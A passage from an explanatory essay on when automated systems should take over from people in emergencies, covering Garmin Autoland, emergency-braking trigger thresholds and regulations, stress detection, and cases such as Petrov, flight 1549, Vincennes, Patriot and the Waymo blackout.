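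On that account, Autoland took over much of the work of two pilots who were coping with an emergency, rather than rescuing pilots who were unable to fly. That may have been valuable, but there is no way to know whether they would have done worse without it. Because the pilots left it in control, there was also no handover back to them in which the machine could make a new mistake.

The flight also showed a drawback of taking over everything. Garmin had concentrated on stopping frightened passengers from touching the wrong controls and given less thought to what conscious pilots might need. One of the King Air's pilots said over the radio that they could talk only on the emergency frequency. To change frequency, they would apparently have had to cancel Autoland altogether. Autoland also cannot break off a landing and climb away for another attempt. If a vehicle had strayed onto the runway,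 the pilots would have had to notice it and take over in the last seconds of the approach. The aircraft's manual did not mention this limit.

A weaker intervention could have left the pilots in control of the radio while the machine flew the aircraft. That would have suited this crew better, but it would have required an interface that both pilots and untrained passengers could use safely.

Autoland is now on more than 2,500 aircraft, but as of October 2026 the King Air flight was its only recorded real-world activation, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). One successful landing shows that the system can work outside a test, but gives almost no indication of how often it would fail.

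### Matching the intervention to the failure

The table below gives the weakest intervention that could correct each failure, provided the machine has assessed the situation correctly. A designer often cannot predict which failure will occur, or whether another will follow, as when a driver misses the danger and then brakes too gently. This is a good reason to combine interventions in stages, as AEB does, and use the stronger ones only when the weaker ones have not worked or there is no time to try them.

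| What goes wrong | Weakest intervention that could correct it | When it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| The person has not noticed the danger but still has time to respond | Warn | A slow or startled person would respond too late |
| The person chooses the right action but does it too weakly | Strengthen the action | The action also comes too late |
| The person freezes, hesitates too long or notices the danger too late | Act when the person does not | The danger calls for a choice that the machine cannot make |
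| The person briefly loses consciousness or orientation | Act when the person does not, then return control | The person does not recover |
| The person presses the wrong pedal or operates the wrong control | Block the action | The harm would happen anyway unless the machine also brakes or recovers |
| The person cannot continue at all | Take over the whole task | The machine cannot finish the task safely |
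| The person acts on false information | None of the five, if the machine uses the same information | An independent source of information is the better remedy |

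## Setting the point at which the machine acts

Once designers have chosen an intervention, they must decide how sure the machine has to be before it acts, because its sensors and software can only estimate the danger. If designers require too little certainty, a car will brake for shadows, but if they require too much, it will sometimes hit people it could have avoided.

### The trigger rule

Let p be the probability that the danger is real, B the harm that acting would prevent if it is, and C the harm that a false activation would do. Acting prevents p × B of harm on average and causes (1 − p) × C, so the machine should act when

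p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C / (B + C)

| B compared with C | Act when p is above | False activations for each real danger at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 1 |
| 5 times as large | 17% | 5 |
| 50 times as large | 2% | 50 |
| 500 times as large | 0.2% | 500 |

These values and all the values of p, B and C that follow are illustrative. If hitting a pedestrian is fifty times as bad as braking for nothing, the machine should brake once the probability of a collision reaches about 2 per cent. At exactly that probability, fifty in fifty-one activations would be false, but the overall share will be lower because many activations will come at higher probabilities. A well-set system can still be wrong most of the time it acts, so a count of false activations is not enough to show that the trigger is too sensitive.

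False activations are hard to avoid because real emergencies are rare. Suppose a car's software assesses a million traffic scenes, and a collision is imminent in only one of them. If the software detects that collision but also wrongly flags one in every 100,000 harmless scenes, it will raise about ten false alarms and one real one. Each alarm then has about a 9 per cent chance of being real, which justifies braking if B is fifty times C, but not if B is only five times C.

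B also depends on what the person would have done without help. If nine in ten drivers would have avoided the collision themselves, the machine prevents only a tenth of the harm, so B falls from fifty times C to five times C and the threshold rises from 2 to 17 per cent. Drivers who do nothing seem to be rare, so a designer who assumes the driver would do nothing will set the trigger too low.

C, the harm from an unnecessary intervention, includes the jolt, the risk to a driver behind who did not choose the system, and the protection lost when a driver switches the system off after too many false alarms. C is smaller when the machine acts less strongly, so a warning can have a lower threshold than full braking.

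### What waiting costs

The rule above compares acting now with never acting. Usually the machine can also wait for better evidence, but some of the harm may then become unavoidable. Take the car at 45 mph that can brake at 0.9 g, and assume that the harm is proportional to the square of the impact speed. If stopping in time is worth 50 times C, braking later is worth the following:

| Distance when full braking starts | Impact speed | B, as a multiple of C |
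|---|---|---|
| 23 m | None | 50 |
| 15 m | 26 mph (43 km/h) | 33 |
| 10 m | 34 mph (54 km/h) | 22 |
| 5 m | 40 mph (64 km/h) | 11 |

Until the car is 23 metres away, waiting costs nothing on a dry road, and the machine should use the time to check what it has detected. At 23 metres, the choice is harder. Suppose that another 0.4 seconds, in which the car covers 8 metres, would remove all doubt. The machine should brake at once only if

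p × (B now − B later) > (1 − p) × C

The difference between B now and B later is about 17 times C, so the threshold is about 5.5 per cent rather than 2 per cent. The machine should wait if the probability is 3 per cent but brake immediately if it is 10 per cent, even though it will then be wrong nine times out of ten. In practice, the extra 0.4 seconds would remove only some of the doubt, so waiting is less attractive than this calculation suggests.

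A designer therefore needs to know how quickly the evidence improves as well as how good it is now. Auto GCAS can wait until the last moment because its map already shows the ground. When a camera is tracking a pedestrian at the kerb, the next half second of footage may provide more information than all the footage so far, but the pedestrian may also step out in that time.

### A narrow trigger for pedal errors

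Systems that counter pedal errors need a different kind of evidence, because the driver is commanding the car to move. Their trigger has to distinguish a driver who has pressed the wrong pedal from one who wants to pull away quickly.

The international rule for such systems is UN Regulation 175. It came into force on 23 June 2025 and has 59 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2024). Its entry into force does not oblige every carmaker to fit the system. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’* explains that Japan proposed the regulation because its older drivers are eight times as likely as others to press the wrong pedal. The regulation covers only cars with automatic transmission, since seven out of eight pedal errors in British crash data involved automatics.

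*ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置について（UN-R175関係）* (2025), from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), outlines the main test for systems that limit acceleration when a driver presses the wrong pedal. The car stands still with the brake on, 1.0 or 1.5 metres from an obstacle, and the tester presses the accelerator all the way down. The car passes if it does not hit the obstacle, or if it hits it at no more than 8 km/h and at least 30 per cent more slowly than it would have been moving with no obstacle there. Japan will require this of new models from September 2028, and of imported cars a year later.

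Few drivers have a good reason to floor the accelerator with a wall one metre ahead, so p is high when the trigger is this narrow. But B is usually small, because a car that accelerates at 3 metres per second squared reaches only about 11 km/h over 1.5 metres, compared with 28 km/h over 10 metres. B is large if a pedestrian is between the car and the wall, because a car moving even at walking pace could seriously injure them.

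MLIT's *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準（R175-01）の概要* describes an amended version that also covers vans up to 3.5 tonnes and cars that are creeping forward when the driver presses the accelerator. A creeping car passes if it avoids the obstacle or suppresses the acceleration by the moment of impact. The ministry lists no maximum impact speed for that case. Japan will apply this version to new models from September 2030 and to models already in production from September 2032.

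Canada's transport department compared the regulation with data from event data recorders in 14 real crashes in which drivers pressed the wrong pedal. The results cast doubt on how many such crashes the minimum requirements would affect, but two UN documents give different accounts of the results. GRVA, the UN working party on automated and connected vehicles, recorded that Canada had presented the crashes at a meeting on 28 November 2025 and that "only a few" would trigger the system. According to a summary of a later presentation by Transport Canada (2026), revised in July 2026, none of the 14 would require intervention under the current criteria.

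Canada may have corrected its analysis between the two presentations, or the presentations may address different questions, since a system built to the regulation might act in a crash where the regulation did not require it to. Neither presentation explains the discrepancy, so the result of "none" is not yet settled. In both, however, most of the 14 crashes fall outside the conditions in which the regulation requires a response.

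Other crash data make that plausible, because about half of the pedal errors that Ekambaram and colleagues examined did not happen at start-up, and most drivers in the American recorder data did not fully press the accelerator. A driver may also hit something much farther than 1.5 metres away. Transport Canada proposed research on longer distances, how fast and how far drivers press the pedal, and how walls appear on radar.

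The analysis of the 14 crashes covers only what the regulation requires; cars on sale may intervene in more situations. Transport Canada tested a 2025 Tesla Model 3, a Subaru Forester and a Toyota Crown Signia using the regulation's own tests and recreations of six of the real crash scenarios. No vehicle had received approval under Regulation 175 as of May 2026, according to a survey by the suppliers' association CLEPA listed on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Existing systems use sonar, radar, one camera or a pair of cameras, and carmakers define their performance in ways that can't be directly compared. A sonar system can follow a fixed distance rule, while one that recognises pedestrians by camera usually relies on a learned model.

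Extending the trigger distance from 1.5 to 10 metres would cover faster and more harmful crashes, but it would also include ordinary driving, such as pressing the accelerator hard to pull out of a side road with other cars nearby. According to GlobalAutoRegs, when governments discussed the idea in 2022, France asked what was known about false positives, and Germany pointed out that such systems might override the driver.

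How the driver moves the pedal might help to tell the cases apart. People usually press an accelerator gradually but stamp on a brake in an emergency, so stamping on the accelerator suggests a mistake. *Research on Pedal Operation Characteristics for Detecting Pedal Misapplication* describes a driving-simulator experiment that compared how fast drivers moved each pedal and how quickly they built up force on it in city and motorway driving. The aim was to find a threshold that would avoid false activations. Besides data on normal driving, designers need to know how drivers press the pedal when they make the error. To find out, researchers in South Korea are examining nine real crashes, using recorder data taken ten times a second.

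Smith's video check showed that even a sharp press of the accelerator is weak evidence of a mistake. But the decision to intervene may not always need to depend on the driver's intention. Holding the car back would also have helped the drivers who accelerated on purpose because they thought the car in front had gone. In those cases, it is better to test whether the car is about to hit something than whether the driver meant to press the pedal.

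Canada, Japan and others are working on a global version of the regulation, and GRVA has discussed whether it should begin with the existing requirements or go further. Transport Canada's research plan for 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, includes tests for false positives and tests at different distances, speeds and pedal movements. A wider trigger might prevent more crashes, but until such results are available, there is no good basis for estimating how many false activations it would cause.

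### How early American law would make cars brake

The main American rule for AEB is Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127), which NHTSA issued in 2024. It requires all new light vehicles to have a collision warning and automatic braking that respond to both vehicles and pedestrians. The systems must operate at up to 90 mph (145 km/h) for a vehicle ahead and up to 45 mph (73 km/h) for a pedestrian.

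A system that operates at those speeds may not prevent every collision. The tests require the car to avoid contact with a stationary vehicle at up to 50 mph if the driver does nothing, and at up to 62 mph if the driver brakes but not hard enough. Some of the pedestrian tests take place in darkness.

A machine must brake earlier to prevent a collision than to reduce its speed. At 30 mph, a car that brakes at 0.9 g must start about 0.76 seconds before impact to avoid contact. A driver who has to move two metres sideways at 0.7 g must start at about the same moment, not counting the time to turn the wheel. At this speed, the machine can therefore wait until the driver can no longer steer clear. At 50 mph, it must brake about 1.26 seconds before impact, half a second before the driver loses the chance to steer clear. During that half second, the car may be unable to distinguish a driver who is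 about to change lanes from one who has not noticed the danger.

The standard has two tests for false activation, both at 50 mph. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind used to cover roadworks, which can produce a strong radar echo. In the other, it passes between two parked cars. In both, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration. The tests check for two known weaknesses, but they cannot measure how often a system brakes without reason. A car that did so once in 100,000 kilometres would almost certainly pass, and so would many that did it more often. NHTSA regarded the tests as a baseline, not a complete check.

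Carmakers may not install a control whose only purpose is to switch AEB off, except in law-enforcement vehicles. They may install one that does so as a side effect, such as a towing mode in which automatic braking would be unsafe. The ban stops annoyed drivers from permanently switching AEB off, but drivers with a badly set system must tolerate its false activations until the carmaker fixes them.

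The carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, objected that avoiding all contact at up to 62 mph was practically impossible with available technology. It also argued that cars would have to brake earlier than drivers expect, and that other cars would then hit them from behind. In November 2024, NHTSA clarified the rules for warning signals, corrected an error in one pedestrian test and denied the petitioners' other requests. Carmakers also challenged the standard in court. According to Nelson Mullins' *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, the court has put the case on hold, and the government told the court in March 2026 that a proposal to give carmakers two more years was coming.

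On 24 November 2026, NHTSA announced a proposal to move the automatic emergency braking deadline for major carmakers from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031, and the deadline for small manufacturers from 2030 to 2032. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the proposal, although some trade reports, including FenderBender's *Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate Extended by Two Years*, describe the change as final. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* encouraged the mistake with its headline, but its text refers to a notice of proposed rulemaking and invites comments for 60 days after publication.

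In the notice, quoted in Land Line's *NHTSA*, the agency refers to "uncertainty in whether the fleet can comply" by the current deadline. Carmakers settle designs years before they sell a car, and they could not sell one that failed to comply. The notice would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add procedures to check that a car detects a fault in its own braking system and alerts the driver.

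NHTSA's evidence for the delay concerns missed or late braking. In preliminary tests of model year 2025 cars, systems had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. These results support the claim that the standard is demanding, but they do not establish that meeting it would cause more false activations, and the agency is still asking for data on that question. A carmaker could meet the standard by making the brakes trigger earlier on the same poor evidence, which would increase false activations, or by fitting better sensors and software, which might reduce them.

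Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety opposes the proposal in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, quotes the group calling the change "an unnecessary delay". The group finds it puzzling that the same department is speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking. The comparison is only partly fair, because many driverless taxis carry laser scanners and other equipment that ordinary family cars lack. But it raises the question of whether the obstacle is the technology or its cost.

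### How serious phantom braking is

Drivers' complaints about phantom braking show that false activations happen and that some are severe. Land Line, a magazine for American truckers, reports that drivers have blamed guardrails on bends and shadows under bridges. In May 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into certain Freightliner trucks after 18 complaints of braking without an obstacle. Some trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane. The investigation was still open in November 2026.

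NHTSA cannot calculate the rate of false activations from the eighteen complaints, because many drivers never report one and some may report justified braking for a danger they did not notice. To judge whether the trigger is well set, NHTSA would also need to know how far the trucks had driven, how often they braked correctly, and how much harm each kind of braking caused or prevented.

The harm from a false activation also varies with the vehicle. Lewie Pugh, who represents truckers, told a House committee in 2024 that a tanker full of moving liquid needs different braking from a trailer full of paper towels. His point is sound, although his association has an interest in resisting a costly requirement. A manufacturer cannot simply copy the trigger from a small car to a 36-tonne truck, which takes longer to stop and so has to brake earlier and on weaker evidence. B may be larger too, because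 a collision with a heavy truck can do much more damage.

### Europe's later trigger, and VERN's objection

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) introduced AEB in stages. Systems first had to detect vehicles and other obstacles. AEB has also had to detect pedestrians and cyclists on new models since July 2024, and on all new cars and vans since 7 July 2026.

The technical rules, in UN Regulation 152, set a less demanding speed requirement than the American ones. They require a car to avoid a stationary vehicle completely only up to about 40 km/h, and allow a slower impact above that. At 40 km/h, braking at 0.9 g has to start about 0.63 seconds before impact, when it is already too late to steer two metres sideways. A European carmaker can therefore meet the requirement with a system that brakes only once the driver can no longer steer around the vehicle. The disadvantage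 is that more of the collisions at higher speeds will still happen, though at reduced speed.

Europe also allows drivers to switch AEB off, but this takes a sequence of actions, and the system comes back on the next time they start the car. A driver who is about to tow a trailer or has a faulty sensor can turn it off for that journey, and a driver who turns it off in a moment of annoyance does not lose the protection permanently.

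The Dutch drivers' association VERN says that experienced drivers often judge traffic better than AEB does, and it may well be right. A driver who sees a cyclist look back and slow down may know that the cyclist will wait, while the car detects only that their paths will cross. The driver then has a better estimate of p in the trigger rule than the machine does.

But a driver can be better on average and still need help in a few critical seconds. An experienced driver who judges 999 cyclists correctly may miss the thousandth while checking a mirror. The law also covers new drivers, tired drivers and drivers in an unfamiliar car. VERN's objection is therefore a good reason to delay braking while an attentive driver can still act, and to require stronger evidence where drivers usually cope, but it is a weaker argument against braking when the driver no longer has time to act.

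### Whether to trigger on the scene or on stress

All these triggers depend on conditions outside the car or on how the driver uses the controls. If stress is the reason for letting a machine act, it may seem more logical to measure stress and intervene when it gets too high. Possible signs include heart rate, sweating, gaze and grip on the steering wheel.

Heart rate, gaze and grip do not directly measure whether a person can cope. Heart rate rises with fear, but also after climbing stairs. Gaze can show that a driver is looking at a phone, but not whether a driver who is looking at the road has understood what they see. A driver may grip the wheel tightly out of fright or because they are about to steer around the danger.

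Some signs also come too late. The skin typically starts to conduct electricity better only one to three seconds after a sudden event, and a better algorithm cannot remove that delay because it comes from the body. A driver who meets an obstacle 50 metres ahead at 45 mph has 1.35 seconds to respond, so the moment to brake may have passed before a computer has measured the change.

Published accuracy figures can make stress detection look more useful for this purpose than it is. In a 2005 experiment, Healey and Picard recorded heart activity, breathing, muscle tension and skin conductance during 24 drives around Boston. Their method distinguished rest, motorway driving and city driving more than 97 per cent of the time. But it needed five minutes of data for each decision, and it identified conditions that the researchers expected to cause different levels of stress, not drivers who were about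 to fail.

In 2018, Philip Schmidt and colleagues tested machine-learning classifiers on data from 15 volunteers wearing chest and wrist sensors. To induce stress, the researchers had the volunteers give a speech and do mental arithmetic in front of an audience. The best classifier distinguished stress from other states with about 93 per cent accuracy. Newer methods may do better, but accuracy on a speaking task is weak evidence of how well a classifier would detect stress in the second before a crash.

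Even 93 per cent accuracy would be too low for a trigger based on stress alone. Suppose a detector recognises 93 per cent of stressful minutes and wrongly flags 7 per cent of the others. If a driver has six stressful minutes in 100 hours of driving, the detector will flag five or six of them correctly and about 420 other minutes by mistake. Only about 1.3 per cent of its alarms will come from real stress, and most of that stress will be unrelated to an imminent collision. The driver may be arguing with a passenger or late for work.

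A trigger based on stress would also miss some of the people who most need help, such as a driver absorbed in a message, who is calm until the impact. It could intervene needlessly when a driver has a racing heart but has seen the danger and is braking correctly. A trigger based on the scene does not depend on how the driver feels.

Measurements of the person are more useful for adjusting a trigger than for replacing it. Gaze is the best candidate, because a camera can detect within a fraction of a second that a driver is looking away. Suppose full braking would prevent harm worth 50 times C if the driver did nothing. If nine in ten attentive drivers would respond in time, the threshold for them is 17 per cent. If only two in ten drivers looking at a phone would respond in time, their threshold is about 2.4 per cent. The car should therefore brake earlier for a distracted driver, provided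 its camera is reliable. When sunglasses, for instance, hide the driver's eyes, the car should use a trigger that doesn't depend on gaze.

The law may restrict such measurements in workplaces. The European Union's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except systems intended for medical or safety reasons. It defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as facial expressions or heart rate. Surprise counts as an emotion, but physical states such as pain and fatigue do not, so the definition excludes systems that detect fatigue in professional pilots and drivers to prevent accidents.

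The examples do not include stress, which is both a bodily and an emotional state, so a company that measures it should not assume that the exclusion for fatigue applies. A system that used a lorry driver's stress only to brake in time to prevent a crash would have a strong claim to the safety exemption. The company would still have to meet the act's other requirements, including telling the driver about the emotion recognition. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 interpret the exemption narrowly, as protecting life and health but not property. The company could not rely on the exemption if it kept the same stress measurements to help decide which drivers to promote.

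## Looking for situations that the machine will misread

The trigger rule works only if p, the machine's estimate of the probability that the danger is real, is roughly right. If the machine is confidently wrong, no threshold will help. The designer therefore has to look for situations that the machine will misread. This is difficult because the designer has usually already allowed for the situations they thought of.

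### What a person may know

People in an emergency often know things that the machine's sensors don't detect. A driver who has heard that half the city has no electricity knows why a traffic light is dark, and expects the next one to be dark too. A driver can also guess what other people intend, for example that a firefighter dragging a hose towards a burning house will not stop to let a car pass, whatever the usual rules of the road. A person may also reject an instrument reading just because it makes no sense, while a machine can reject a false reading if its designers gave it a second sensor and a rule for choosing between the two.

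If the machine lacks such knowledge, a frightened person who understands the situation should overrule it, provided that time and stress allow them to use what they know. Their information must also be independent of the machine's, or they will repeat its mistake. Even then, they can be wrong to doubt the machine. The commander of Loganair flight 6780 thought that lightning had damaged his controls, but he was working against a functioning autopilot.

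### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes this as a time of high tension between the Soviet Union and the West. Software that processed satellite signals by fixed rules reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then several more. Petrov correctly judged the alarm to be false.

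Petrov was under severe stress. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled sitting for a few seconds while a siren howled, staring at a red screen with the word "launch" on it. He knew he should pick up the phone, but he "couldn't move". He froze, at least briefly, but still judged correctly.

Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives three reasons Petrov doubted the alert, based on Petrov's own account. Petrov thought a surprise attack unlikely even at such a tense time. He expected any American attack to involve far more than a handful of missiles. He also knew that the satellite system, which had formally entered service only nine months earlier, sometimes raised false alarms. Petrov also told the BBC that the alert had seemed too clear. It had supposedly passed 28 or 29 separate checks, which he doubted was possible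 in the circumstances.

His crew found no fault in the equipment or the software, but they could not confirm a launch when they looked at the satellite picture. The picture came from the same sensors as the alert, so it was a check on the software but not on the satellite. Ground radar showed nothing either, as Russia Matters reports, but it detects missiles only when they rise above the horizon, and missiles launched from America a few minutes earlier would still have been below it. A Soviet commission reportedly concluded that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting.

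Petrov's reasons amount to an estimate of p. Suppose, for illustration, that on any given night the chance of an American attack was one in a million and the chance of a false alarm was one in a thousand. Even if the satellites never missed a real attack, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. If only one attack in a hundred would begin with so few missiles, while false alarms usually looked like this one, the chance that this alarm was real falls to about one in 100,000. The software rated the alert's reliability "highest" without accounting for any of this. It could have done the same calculation if someone had supplied the figures, so Petrov's advantage was what he knew, not a kind of reasoning that no machine could copy.

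He was much less sure than the calculation suggests. Thirty years later, he put the odds at 50-50.

The popular claim that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war is doubtful. In the BBC's account, he kept the alarm from his superiors, and Soviet protocol would have required retaliation. According to Podvig, the alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, Petrov's assessment followed it, and the military would probably have recognised the error anyway. If they had not, they could at most have issued a preliminary command, which made a launch possible but did not order one. They would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. This procedure gave people time to discover a mistake and probably did more to prevent a war than Petrov's intuition.

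### Thirty-five seconds over New York

On 15 January 2009, geese disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 soon after it took off from LaGuardia Airport. The Airbus A320 climbed to about 3,060 feet and landed in the Hudson River 3 minutes and 13 seconds later. Air traffic control offered the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, several runways. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, he answered one offer by saying he was not sure he could make any runway. He chose the river, and all 155 people on board survived.

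The NTSB, the American accident investigation board, examined whether he could have turned back. In April 2009, pilots recreated the accident in an Airbus engineering simulator. Of the 15 usable runs in which the pilot turned towards an airport as soon as the engines lost thrust, 8 ended in a successful landing. Pilots landed on LaGuardia's runway 13 in 5 of 7 attempts, on its runway 22 in 2 of 6, and at Teterboro Airport in New Jersey in 1 of 2.

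The investigators then added a 35-second delay for the time a real crew would need to recognise how much thrust they had lost and decide what to do. They reported one run with this delay, an attempt to land on runway 13, which failed.

One run is too few to measure how much such a delay lowers the chances of success, but it must lower them. In the 40 seconds after its highest point, the real aircraft lost about 1,400 feet, though it gained some speed in exchange. The simulator pilots knew beforehand what would happen and what they would do, yet nearly half of their immediate turns failed. If the captain had turned at once, without finding out whether either engine would recover, he would have risked the lives of everyone on board, and of people on the ground, on roughly even odds. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the NTSB concluded in favour of his decision.

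Much of the 35 seconds before a pilot turns towards an airport is taken up by work that someone has to do, but on a flight recorder the delay would look like hesitation. A machine that took over because the pilot had not yet turned would interrupt that work.

A machine might do the work faster, since a computer can calculate how far an aircraft can glide in a fraction of a second, but its designers would have to foresee the situation. Airbus designed its checklist for the loss of both engines for altitudes above 20,000 feet, because airliners spend most of their time high up, and told investigators that it had not considered a low-altitude version. Sullenberger's crew completed nine of the fifteen steps in the first of the checklist's three parts and had no time to start the other two parts, one of which covered ditching. An automatic system would have had no view of the river, and one designed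 on the same assumption as the checklist could have had the same gap.

### Two air-defence systems and the people who ran them

The US Navy's Aegis and the US Army's Patriot are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. They use fixed rules to classify each object they detect by its speed, position, electronic emissions and reply to an identification signal. Both have an automatic mode in which they fire unless a person stops them. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services used the systems.

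The Navy trained its crews to rely on their own judgement. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis had worked correctly and showed a civilian aircraft climbing, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

The Vincennes crew was under extreme stress. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before. These warnings are also the kind of context that people are supposed to use better than machines. Petrov did not expect an attack and doubted an alarm that turned out to be false, while the Vincennes crew expected an attack and misread a correct display. Context helps only if it leads people to expect the right thing. Stress may have distorted what the crew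 perceived, or a calm crew with the same warnings might have made the same mistake. The facts of the shootdown fit both explanations, so the case does not establish how much of the error came from stress.

The Army's guidance, by contrast, made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a crew facing a ballistic missile has very little time. Critics said the Army's training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot twice misclassified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some of the friendly-fire incidents that Kahn and colleagues examined, a person confirmed the target before the system fired, as its semi-automatic mode required.

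Kahn and colleagues attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even against contrary evidence. Operators had learned to trust Patriot after its success in the Gulf War of 1991. Soviet operators had learned to distrust their early-warning system, and Podvig lists the system's poor reputation among the factors that reduced the danger of nuclear war. This is a problem for anyone who relies on people to catch a machine's mistakes, because the more reliable the machine is, the less reason its operators have to doubt it and the less likely they are to notice when it is wrong.

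| Case | Time to decide | Information from outside the machine | Stress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov, 1983 | Minutes | Knowledge of how an attack would look and of past false alarms | Severe, by his own account | The person corrected the machine |
| US Airways 1549, 2009 | About three minutes | The view from the cockpit | Very likely, but nobody measured it | The person made a sound choice, with no time to reach the checklist's part on ditching |
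| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Minutes | Warnings of an attack, which misled the crew | Extreme | The people misread a correct display |
| Patriot, 2003 | Very little | None that stopped the engagement | Unclear | The people accepted the machine's error |

Stress does not distinguish the good decisions in the table from the bad ones. Time and outside information distinguish them a little better, although four famous cases are too few to establish a rule. None of the good decisions took place within the two or three seconds a driver has before a collision.

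### Robotaxis in scenes they were not ready for

Robotaxis, like many AEB systems, use learned models to recognise what is around them, and they have encountered far more unusual scenes than any test track could offer. Their mistakes indicate what kinds of scene cause trouble, but not how often AEB would fail, because robotaxis control the car continuously whereas AEB acts only in an emergency.

*What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, an IEEE Spectrum article by a former senior safety adviser to NHTSA, describes several early failures, mostly involving Cruise, which stopped operating in 2024. Its cars drove over fallen power lines and through scenes where firefighters were working, and one firefighter had to break a window to get a car out of the way. In June 2022, a Cruise car turning left predicted that an oncoming car would also turn, although the oncoming car was travelling too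 fast to do so. The Cruise car stopped in the middle of the junction, and the other car hit it.

In March 2023, another Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus. The car's laser scanner had detected the bus correctly, but the software rejected the scanner's data in favor of a learned model's estimate of where the back of the bus would be, which was based on the dimensions of an ordinary bus. Petrov also trusted his expectations over what the computer reported, but in his case the expectations were more accurate. Making it easier for a machine to reject its sensor data would therefore prevent some misreadings and cause others.

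In Atlanta and Austin in 2025, Waymo's self-driving cars drove past school buses that had stopped for children, and the company recalled its software that December. A stopped bus is large and easy to detect, but a driver also has to know that a child may run out from behind it and that the law therefore requires traffic to wait.

The best-documented recent case is a power cut on 20 December 2025 that affected nearly a third of San Francisco, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reports that traffic lights went dark and Waymo cars stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing. According to a photo caption in that article, the cars stopped because they failed to detect the traffic lights.

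Waymo gives a different explanation. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, which is the correct rule, but occasionally request confirmation that this is the safest choice. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited too long for an answer. The company also says that the scale of the outage and the number of dark signals were the main causes of the gridlock.

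This is the company's own account, and nobody can calculate a success rate from the 7,000 crossings without knowing how many cars got stuck and for how long. But the mechanism is plausible. If a remote team can answer 50 requests a minute and 40 arrive, nobody waits long. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 10 a minute, and after half an hour a car sending a new request waits six minutes. A human check that works well on an ordinary day can therefore become too slow when demand rises by half.

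If Waymo is right, most of the cars that got stuck had not misread the signal. Stress played no part in their hesitation, which happened because their software requested human confirmation of something it had probably got right. Designers add such checks because people may understand a scene better than the machine does, but the blackout is evidence that the checks can cause delays when many machines need them at once.

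Philip Koopman, a safety expert and emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, considers the blackout a warning of what could happen in a major earthquake. Yoshida reports his argument in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* Human drivers vary, so when one misjudges an unfamiliar scene, the next may not. Cars with the same software tend to fail in the same way at the same time, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If 98 per cent of 1,000 robotaxis handle a dark signal correctly, the other 20 can each block a junction that an ambulance needs.

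The cars can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford Law School, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others during the blackout, so someone might have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the operator's system handles each car separately.

Waymo responded on the day by telling its cars to pull over and park, and then brought them back to its depots in waves. In January 2026, Smart Cities Dive reported that the company was updating the whole fleet to give the cars more context about regional power cuts. The update is sensible, and it weakens the claim that humans will always have the advantage in context, because an operator can supply some of that context as data. But it addresses the failure that has just happened, and Koopman is concerned about the next one, which might be a flood or an earthquake that also cuts the connection between the cars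 and the people meant to help them.

### The cases that nobody hears about

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often people or machines are right. People retell Petrov's story because it is dramatic and involved the threat of nuclear war. Serious errors by people or machines also attract attention, but the daily successes of an automatic system attract almost none. When a car automatically brakes in time for a cyclist, there is no wreck and usually no report, and the driver may believe they would have stopped anyway.

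Flight 1549 included a little-known automatic intervention. An Airbus simulation found that the aircraft's flight-envelope protection, a fixed-rule system, was active from 150 feet down to the water. In the last seconds, it reduced the effect of the captain's commands to pull the nose up. This may have prevented a stall, made the landing harder than he wanted, or both. Luck also played a part. AVweb's *NTSB Releases “Miracle” Report* lists good visibility, calm winds, the rafts on board and the rescuers nearby among the factors that the NTSB credited besides the crew's skill. The first ferry reached the aircraft within about four minutes. The same decision would have been just as reasonable on a foggy night, but it could have killed many of the passengers.

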